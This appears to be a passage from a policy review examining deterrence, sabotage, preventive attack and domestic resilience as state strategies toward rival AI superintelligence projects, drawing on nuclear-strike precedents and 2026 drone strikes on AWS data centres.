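**Can a government communicate it?** This condition is easier to meet, since a government could explain its red line in private or in the new US-China dialogue on AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The Chinese account of the September summit included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", which would be hard to reconcile with research that AI systems carry out alone. But the principle leaves open how much control is enough, and a threat of sabotage would be out of place in talks meant to build confidence.

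**Would the rival believe in the threat?** The first question is whether the state could carry it out. The best-known critique from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates its central point that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed the largest sites are. Both points can be right because they concern different campaigns. Arden might plausibly threaten to interrupt one very large training run in one known complex, even if it has no hope of ending Boria's whole AI programme.

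Willingness is harder to establish between nuclear powers, because the target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the Trump administration declared that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to weigh that risk against the risk of American dominance, and might prefer the latter. They would also be attacking something that most people regard as ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless activity. But they think a state might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. A threat to act is therefore hard to believe until the evidence is plain, and by then there may be little time left to act.

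Deterrence works only if a government expects to lose more than it gains by pursuing superintelligence, and the premises of MAIM make this condition hard to meet. If superintelligence brings lasting security and control over every rival, a government will accept heavy losses for a chance to build it, and even heavier losses if it thinks a rival will build it first.

The rival's leaders probably weigh costs and benefits, though perhaps not in the way that the state making the threat assumes. Abecassis notes that leaders are often averse to risk, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop them even if the gamble looks good on average. But fear of a rival's success can make a cautious leader reckless. Private firms also do much of the work, and a government may be afraid to restrain them because doing so could spoil its own chance of winning.

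### A threat that needs what it is meant to win

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they no longer depend on espionage alone. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat isn't credible without the inspections it is meant to secure. Suppose Arden demands access to the Borian complex and says it will disable any fully automated research there. Boria's leaders know that Arden can't see what the computers are doing, so they don't believe Arden will know when to act, and they refuse.

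The deterring state could instead threaten to attack targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites with no connection to AI, unless Boria lets the inspectors in. Abecassis considers this possible but apparently unprecedented, and expects states to resist such blackmail. Anything they disclosed under such pressure would also need very careful checking.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gentler solution, in which deterrence begins with each state's own spying and grows into a system of shared verification. This is more promising than the charge of circularity suggests, because deterrence can begin with incomplete knowledge. If Boria thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Arden would notice a forbidden project, Arden's threat already has some deterrent effect. Boria may also admit a few inspectors so that Arden doesn't mistake a cloud service for a forbidden project. Arden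 then sees more, which makes its threat more credible and gives Boria more reason to cooperate.

A state under threat may respond by hiding its work. To prevent this, supporters of MAIM have to ask developers to stay exposed to rivals. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists two policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, which are to build data centres far from other important infrastructure and not to pursue the highest level of computer security. The second is a lot to ask, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably open to other thieves as well, and the broader strategy that includes MAIM also aims to keep powerful AI away from terrorists.

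Abecassis would rather move the red line to something outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites and trade records already provide some of the evidence, so this line is much easier to monitor than one drawn at fully automated research, which is hard to observe from outside. But it also forbids much more. A state could give up fully automated research and keep its chatbots, medical models and weather forecasts, but it would lose some of those benefits under a limit on large data centres. A rival therefore has much more reason to defy the broader line.

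### Denial, punishment and delay

Deterrence by denial means persuading a rival that its attempt will fail, for example by arming an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment means persuading the rival that it will end up worse off even if it succeeds, as when governments threaten sanctions. MAIM starts with denial, because the lower rungs of its escalation ladder target the AI project itself. The top rung is punishment, since it includes attacks on other assets.

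A calculation shows how reliable sabotage must be for denial alone to deter a rival. Suppose Boria's leaders score success at 100, restraint at 0 and a failed attempt at −10. If sabotage stops the project with probability p, an attempt scores 100(1 − p) − 10p on average, which is above zero until p reaches about 91%. Now suppose Arden also threatens a punishment that would lower Boria's score by 60 whether or not the project succeeds. The attempt then stops being worthwhile once p passes about 36%. Punishment makes up for unreliable sabotage, but Arden would also suffer in the resulting conflict, so Boria has more reason to think Arden is bluffing. If the project succeeds, Boria may also be able to prevent the punishment. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can in effect veto the other side's threat.

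Sabotage is unlikely to be 91% reliable. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In tabletop exercises, where players act out an international crisis, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects. Both sides carried on more slowly, and neither sabotage nor even missile strikes stopped AI development in any of these games. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small, and the players' beliefs about sabotage affected the outcomes, so the exercises are weak evidence about what real attacks would do.

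Whether delay can deter depends partly on which side is delayed. In MAIM, the advantage comes from being well ahead, and Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A leader with a six-month lead that expects to lose a year can no longer count on finishing first. That is a substantial threat, even though its project would survive. But if the two sides delay each other equally, the gap stays the same and neither gains a reason to stop, which is roughly what happened in the exercises. Delay may still be useful to a state that fears an accident more than defeat, since it leaves more time for safety research.

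The RAND critics argue, more sharply, that a state which halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a fair reply as long as the red line is narrow. A government that gives up only fully automated research keeps its data centres and most of its industry, so it loses much less by complying than by being attacked. Most of the objection still applies under Abecassis's broader red line.

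AI could also remove milder threats, such as covert sabotage, by making frontier projects much better at detecting intruders and keeping them out. If sabotage stopped working, a state that still wanted to deter its rival would have to rely on missiles alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider dangerously unstable. Its leaders would have no option between doing nothing and starting a war.

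### Can an unclear line still deter?

The critics agree that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it does have one, automated research, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney adds that Russia can't be sure what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

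These examples show that a state can be vague about its response. In each of them, though, the facts are fairly clear, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, and radar can follow an aircraft. With automated AI research, the watching state may not know whether the event has happened. The rival may also suspect that nobody can tell, which weakens the threat in a way that vagueness about the response doesn't. The comparison with law fails for a similar reason, because a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable, and Arden and Boria have no court to do this. Hendrycks and Khoja have shown that a red line need not be precise, but a state still has to be able to tell when its rival is near it.

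They next reply that the early steps of escalation can serve as warnings. If talks fail, a state can use a minor act of sabotage to show that its rival has gone too far and that worse may follow. This is the best answer to the charge that threats against a nuclear power are not credible, because a state can demonstrate its resolve without risking everything at once. A rival that disbelieves repeated warnings, as the United States might disbelieve China's, would then have stronger evidence that they are serious.

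But sabotage works as a warning only if the rival understands it. That is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's other claim, that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. If a Borian training run fails for no obvious reason, the engineers may blame a software fault. If they find an intruder but can't tell who sent it, they don't know which state they have provoked or what they did to provoke it. Arden can make sabotage a warning only by claiming responsibility, at least privately, and that exposes it to retaliation.

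Hendrycks and Khoja also expect to learn from a rival's response. If the rival dismisses demands for openness and fortifies its project, they think it has given "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That inference is much too strong. A peaceful country would also strengthen its defences after someone sabotaged its data centres, and it would need to guard against thieves and terrorists. Arden would have reason for concern if a rival fortified its project and refused to talk, but it would be reckless to treat this as proof of belligerence.

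### Is the race to blame?

Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity and attacks because it misreads what it sees. Jason Ross Arnold worries that rivals can barely observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race for superintelligence, which they say would frighten states into sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. On this view, agreed escalation ladders and regular talks should make a mistaken attack less likely.

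The reply is sound if states would otherwise attack each other's projects without warning, but Mazarr doubts that they would. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If this is how the two sides see the contest, a public doctrine of sabotage could create the suspicion it is supposed to manage. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and stronger defences at home. He also points out that MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike to keep the peace, whereas under MAD peace depended on neither nuclear power being able to gain by striking first.

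Defenders of MAIM can answer that the calm may not last. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change both governments' minds, and Rendall and colleagues expect a visible intelligence explosion to do so. A government that hadn't thought about red lines beforehand would have to improvise them in a crisis. This is a stronger argument for the preparatory parts of MAIM, such as talks about thresholds and an understanding of how each side would respond, than for announcing a policy of sabotage now.

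Delaney has estimated the odds that the argument holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the state making threats. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that, if that happened, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an argument can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely.

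Delaney thinks that even if the threats worked at first, the result would last only if each side could check that the other had stopped. Delaney therefore recommends that both supporters and opponents of MAIM invest in verification research.

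## Monitoring to intervene

Verification research takes years, and a rival may ignore threats in the meantime. If Boria goes ahead, Arden's analysts could track its project until it succeeded, but monitoring alone wouldn't protect anyone. Some people who fear superintelligence therefore want governments to be ready to stop a project by sabotage or force.

### The case for acting

The argument rests on three assumptions: the project could kill everyone or leave every other state at its owner's mercy, nobody could reverse the result, and talks and threats have failed. A government that accepts all this can't wait for certainty, because only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive evidence. It also doesn't need to destroy Boria's whole AI industry. A two-year delay might be enough if governments used it to reach an agreement or researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

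Suppose Arden's leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. They expect an attack to cut this to 6% by buying time, but also to carry a 2% chance of starting a major war. If the catastrophe is human extinction, they could reasonably accept the risk of war. But suppose Boria responds by rebuilding hurriedly and in secret, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%. Arden would then have risked a war and made extinction more likely. High stakes don't justify an attack that increases the danger, so the case for attacking depends on what the attack would achieve.

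Some experts doubt that a rival's success would end other states' independence. One concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that AGI is unlikely to make its owner highly confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear state in a first strike. Such a state could still answer threats with nuclear ones. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. These are good reasons to be less afraid of domination, but they don't address the fear of an accident, because the nuclear weapons that may deter a government from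 misusing its AI can't stop it from losing control of the AI.

### Enforcing a treaty and acting alone

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a 2023 article for TIME, he proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The members would already have stopped their own projects, but they would be using force against a country that had never accepted the moratorium.

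Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, members could take "protective actions" against a member or an outsider if there is credible evidence of a forbidden project. These actions range from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members should first try milder measures such as sanctions. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the treaty's organisation has verified that the threat is over.

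A state acting alone chooses its own red line, judges its own evidence, and may be running a similar project itself. If Arden bombs Boria's data centre while building superintelligence at home, Boria has good reason to think Arden is seeking dominance, and it can't count on the attacks ending if it complies. Under a treaty, the attackers have also given up building superintelligence, and Boria can end the confrontation by letting inspectors confirm that it has stopped.

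A treaty would also help prevent targeting errors, because fewer buildings would be unexplained once members had registered their chips and sites. But it wouldn't make a violator weaker. If the United States or China broke the rules, the other members would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and they might well decline. Military enforcement is more credible against smaller states, but most frontier AI projects are elsewhere.

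### What an intervening state has to know

A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that American policymakers run a scenario exercise on a Chinese AGI project to work out when and how they might intervene. Stokes has said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. They would need more intelligence for this than for verification or deterrence.

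To intervene, a state would need to be confident about one particular project. Partial knowledge can be enough for deterrence, but if Arden attacks a complex that has a one-in-three chance of housing a dangerous project, it will probably hit something else. General evidence that Boria's leaders want superintelligence doesn't help much. Arden has to know what the site is doing now, because a data centre can switch from cloud services to a training run without any change to the building.

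The agencies would also need to know which of the project's resources its owner couldn't soon replace. A power cut might stop work for days, while losing a large stock of scarce chips might stop it for a year or more. Analysts can't learn this by studying the site alone, because the owner may have spare chips in other buildings, engineers who could move and copies of the weights elsewhere.

The chance to intervene begins when the evidence is good enough to justify an attack, and ends when the project finishes or spreads beyond reach. With AI, the evidence might become good enough too late. CNAS warns that AGI may not emerge at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe.

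An estimate of who an attack would harm has to include the data centre's customers as well as its staff. A large data centre may serve thousands of customers, and an outsider may not know who they are. A state might also place likely targets near civilians to make retaliation for an attack more believable, as Karl Mueller notes in his chapter on preventing such attacks in Kreps and colleagues.

Finally, Arden needs to find out whether the action worked, just when its information is likely to get worse. Boria will hunt for spies, change its communications and keep inspectors away from the damage. By contrast, inspectors who lose sight of a project under a treaty can at least ask to come back.

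### When leaders might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what might lead a government to launch a preventive attack. Such an attack aims to weaken a rival before an expected threat has fully developed, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that is about to happen. The paper builds a framework of variables and applies it to three scenarios. RAND later published a fuller version of the study, and Clark (2025) quotes its four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research.

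The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders have more reason to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these gains to be quick and lasting. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

The second variable is how well an attack would work. Spreading work over several protected data centres, with spare capacity, makes an attack less effective. The third is what the attacker could lose, including through retaliation. But a threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, which Mueller compares to a chess player willing to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

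The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict can include a stronger rival making demands the leaders can't refuse, even without fighting. A government that expects to face those demands in five years may prefer a dangerous confrontation now, while it still has a chance.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, since leaders would need to believe that an attack on AI could succeed, perhaps against many targets, without starting a general war. More surprisingly, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the fuller version, finds that preventive attacks appear relatively more likely to be attempts to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect to use it in the attack, while a state that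 is behind has to act on a forecast. If so, a country in second place should worry about what the leading state will do after it wins, as well as about the race.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), by contrast, describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This doesn't contradict the RAND study, which compared likelihoods, because the game shows only that players sometimes choose force. Neither is evidence of what a government would do with real cities at risk.

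Time pressure may matter as much as the balance of power. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Doing so could also remove a chance for a sceptical official to ask whether analysts had misread a photograph.

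Two governments could also sabotage each other without either having a good case for it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but the model predicts mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten everyone, such as loss of control. Because these results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, the model explains how mutual sabotage could arise but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

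China may not see the payoffs this way. Mueller thinks its leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy what China hoped to steal. But he also recalls Japan in 1941, when leaders who found the status quo intolerable started a disastrous war.

### The nuclear record

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks are the closest real precedents for intervening against a rival's AI project. They differ in how much the attackers knew and whether the target rebuilt.

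On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The site was publicly known, and French technicians and international inspectors had access to it. Israel knew that the reactor had not yet received its fuel, so bombing it would not spread radioactive material. It knew much less about whether Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and Iraq never replaced the reactor.

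Israel's attack removed a reactor that others could watch, but Iraq then worked in secret on enriching uranium for most of the next decade. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, and the war and the inspections ended it.

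Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was a better target. Israel had photographs from inside the building, which North Korea had helped build. American agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush later wrote that he declined to bomb it because of that low confidence. Israel looked at much the same evidence and destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

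Syria denied that the reactor had existed, cleared the ruins and put up another building. It did not strike back, perhaps because Israel kept quiet about the attack until 2018, which let President Assad pretend that nothing much had happened. Nobody has found a replacement reactor. This is the clearest success in the record, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very hard anyway.

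Stuxnet, the computer worm that struck Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, required far more detailed knowledge. Its makers, who most experts believe were American and Israeli, understood the equipment well enough to damage it while operators blamed ordinary faults. Around the end of 2009, Iran removed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, but it soon installed new ones, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of how long the worm delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years. By 2013 Iran had around 19,000 centrifuges, about twice as many as before. The limits Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which inspectors checked, held the programme back more than Stuxnet had, until the United States left the agreement in 2018.

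The attacks of June 2025 were much larger. Inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Yet American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel began bombing on 13 June, hitting facilities and killing nuclear scientists, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

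A leaked early American assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could then no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. By attacking, the United States and Israel, the countries best placed to judge the damage, had lost one of their main sources of information about it. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, they attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In response, Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports.

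### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026, some of those drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. The Guards were not trying to stop an AI project, but the attack shows that drones can damage the kind of building such projects rely on.

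The strikes cut power and damaged the structures, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon divides each region into several separate "availability zones" so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. In the Emirates, two of the three zones went offline together. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard backup arrangements failed because they did not allow for physical damage to several sites at once. Banks, payment firms and the delivery platform Careem reported disruption.

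Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months. In September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, described the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

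A few drones put large data centres out of use for more than six months, about as long as Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of the US lead over China. That supports the claim that such sites are fragile. But Amazon was repairing them during a war and could send its customers elsewhere, so a government determined to restart an AI project might work faster. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in one place.

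### What carries over to AI

A frontier AI developer has little reason to keep its most valuable data, the model's weights, in one place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Iran's missing uranium was also a small, portable product of very large facilities, but weights can be stored in many places at once, and destroying one copy does not affect the others. An attack after training has finished may therefore destroy a data centre without destroying the model.

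Before training finishes, the hardware matters more. Suppose Boria needs 100 days for a training run and has all its chips in one complex. If Arden destroys the complex on day 50, Boria still has its saved progress but nothing to run it on, and building a comparable site could take more than a year. If the chips are instead spread evenly over ten sites that can share the work, three attacks on Boria's territory on day 50, each destroying one site, would leave 70% of the computing power. The remaining 50 days of work would then take about 71, a delay of three weeks.

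Real projects can't always move between sites so smoothly, and a country that can't buy the best chips would struggle to replace those it lost. Intervention is therefore most promising against a single large training run in a country with few spare chips, but someone has to recognise the run while it is still going on. The algorithms would also survive, because researchers know them and keep them in ordinary files. Iraq had to switch to a slower method after losing Osirak, but a laboratory that already knows how to train its model may not have to make a similar switch, because it only needs somewhere else to train.

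The nuclear cases may also make attacks on AI projects look safer than they would be. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked them. The United States and China have them, and Mueller expects their arsenals to discourage large attacks on each other's AI industries. Smaller, deniable attacks would be less likely to start a war, but he points out that they may also achieve less. He advises against such secret operations unless a government is confident they are worthwhile and is ready for the consequences of exposure.

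Iraq's move into secrecy probably applies most directly to AI. An attack would give Boria a strong reason to scatter its chips, hide its research and refuse inspections. Even without an attack, fear of one encourages dispersal, which the RAND study recommends as a way to make preventive attacks less tempting. A treaty's register could still list dispersed sites, but inspectors would have more to visit, and an undeclared site would be harder to spot among many small sites than among a few very large ones.

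## Monitoring to prepare at home

A country can make itself harder to attack, without threatening anyone, by spreading out its data centres. Two proposals from RAND researchers base their whole strategy on steps like this. Both would have a government watch its rival's AI projects closely, mainly to learn what it must prepare for and to keep a mistaken fear from starting a war.

### Resilient Equilibrium

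Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. Many of the gains would take years to matter because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no country would gain control over the rest in a single moment. Mazarr worries more about a long series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI or a model causing serious harm on its own. The runaway attack on Hugging Face may have been an early example.

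Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid using its new abilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others, and would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Intelligence agencies would learn as much as they could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, work he thinks will come to matter more than reporting on rival armed forces.

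Mazarr treats resilience as central. This means protecting the AI industry by hiding, dispersing and defending its sites, and protecting society through much better computer security, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed.

Suppose Arden learns that Boria has pulled ahead in AI that finds flaws in software. Under this strategy, Arden would repair its power grid and banking systems, spend more on that kind of AI, and repeat its promise not to attack. It could do this without knowing which Borian building houses the system.

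Arden would still threaten retaliation, but only for an attack Boria had carried out. Arden's agencies would have to show who was responsible for a blackout, which can be difficult, but they wouldn't have to judge how close Boria's researchers were to superintelligence.

### Riding out the transition

In Cold War strategy, a nuclear force that could "ride out" an attack and still retaliate didn't have to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

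An anonymous review of the paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes two new bodies that would do this work. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help the armed forces develop countermeasures quickly. If Boria were ahead, Arden's analysts would try to work out which weapons Boria's AI could improve. If they identified drone swarms, engineers would start on a defence before Boria had the drones in service.

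The review also lists assumptions behind an all-out sprint to AGI: that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals won't attack in the meantime, that the lead will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to work even if some of these assumptions are false.

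A country that is behind can also try to copy the leader. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stealing the technology might help the country catch up, but it would undermine the reassurance that Mazarr wants, because a laboratory that finds an intruder in its network may suspect sabotage.

### Why preparation might prevent an attack

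Leaders decide whether to attack by comparing the likely result with what they expect if they don't. Suppose Arden's leaders score attacking at −30, because it risks war, and not attacking at −50, because Arden is unprepared for a more powerful Boria. They would attack. If better defences raised the second score to −15, they would hold back, even though Boria's project was just as advanced.

Resilience also gives Boria less reason to strike Arden. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little to a country's power to attack others, which makes them less provocative than missiles. They can still be expensive, and the country pays for them in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks. An attacker can choose the weakest point, so a half-finished programme may provide little protection. Private firms own most of the American sites,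 and they may refuse to give up efficiency to guard against a threat they don't take seriously.

Boria might also interpret these defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw much the same conclusion about a rival that fortified its project and refused demands for openness. If Arden adopted Mazarr's strategy while Boria adopted MAIM, Arden's defences could therefore provoke the sabotage they were meant to prevent. It would help to explain the defences in advance and to begin with hospitals and power grids, which few people would mistake for part of a weapons programme.

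### What a government needs to know

To prepare at home, Arden needs a broad picture of what Boria's best systems can do, how fast they are improving and how widely its armed forces and companies use them. CNAS recommends tracking the performance of frontier systems and the inputs to AGI, such as chips and electricity, which Arden can estimate for the whole country. If Boria had the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips, the unexplained complex would hold about 8% of them. A mistake about who used the complex would barely change the national estimate, though it could ruin the case for an air strike.

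Much of the evidence is public. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same RAND volume, mentions published test results, companies' accounts of their models, and signs of how much compute they use. Arden's experts can also test the models that Boria's companies sell or release. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter, expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs fairly visible, but warn that a government could hide military work behind its commercial industry. Broad monitoring therefore still needs spies, particularly to learn how the armed forces use AI after they acquire it.

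Mistakes in preparing at home are usually easier to correct than mistakes in an attack. If Arden overestimates Boria's skill at hacking, it may secure its hospitals' computers sooner than necessary, but the work will still keep out ordinary criminals. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, along with "no-regrets" actions the government could take. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also look for "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever forecast turns out to be right.

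Underestimating a rival's progress is more dangerous than overestimating it, because defences take time to build. Suppose Arden needs six months to protect its power grid against a new kind of cyberattack. With nine months' warning it finishes in time, but with four it is exposed for two months. Analysts can misjudge when the rival will be able to attack, as long as their error is smaller than the time Arden has to spare.

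False alarms can do harm too, if they persuade a government to race. The RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe began with intelligence reports that China had launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Participants had to judge whether the timetable was believable. They often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations, which would speed up American companies. If such a report were wrong, that response could give China a reason to start the programme.

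### Findings that could calm a rival

Kreps argues that states miscalculate mainly because they are uncertain about each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a fast race with reasonable openness could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed, because competition tempts developers to cut corners. He notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. A government could follow Kreps's advice on openness but not on speed, and Mazarr's strategy comes close to this.

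Rivals can most easily exchange findings about dangers they share. Arden could warn Boria that a terrorist group was using AI to design a pathogen, without revealing much about either country's best models. CNAS (2025) suggests discussing the best ways to respond to AI incidents even with adversaries, and the new US-China incident channel could be used for such exchanges.

Evidence about who caused an incident is especially useful because it makes threats of retaliation more credible and can protect a rival from false accusations. If a training run in Arden fails and investigators trace the fault to a criminal gang, Arden has no reason to retaliate against Boria. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks plainly desirable, and counts it among many measures that help one part of a strategy without doing much to undermine the others.

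Openness reassures a rival only when the facts are reassuring. If Boria published accurate results showing that its AI was two years ahead, Arden might be more frightened. Mueller advises a country in the lead to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. But he acknowledges that companies get more attention than the government on this subject, and that extravagant claims help them attract investors.

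### If the first superintelligence is decisive

Preparing at home may be useless if the first country to build superintelligence can overwhelm any defence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. People other than MAIM's supporters share this worry. RAND's Jim Mitre warned senators that AGI might give its owner a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

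The *Analytical Evaluation Report* considers this the central weakness of the Rideout strategy, because an AI system, unlike a nuclear warhead, might improve itself. Suppose Boria's first major advance takes 12 months, the next six and the one after that three, while Arden needs four months to counter each. Arden would counter the first advance before the second arrived, but it would still be working on the second when the third arrived, and it would never catch up if the pattern continued.

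The reviewer also finds a contradiction in how Frelinger and Mueller treat intelligence. They doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect a new agency to notice dangerous applications early enough to counter them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a new missile or drone has to go through testing, production and training, which all leave traces. A cyberweapon leaves far fewer, so the objection is strongest for cyberweapons, where a lead in AI might also take effect most quickly.

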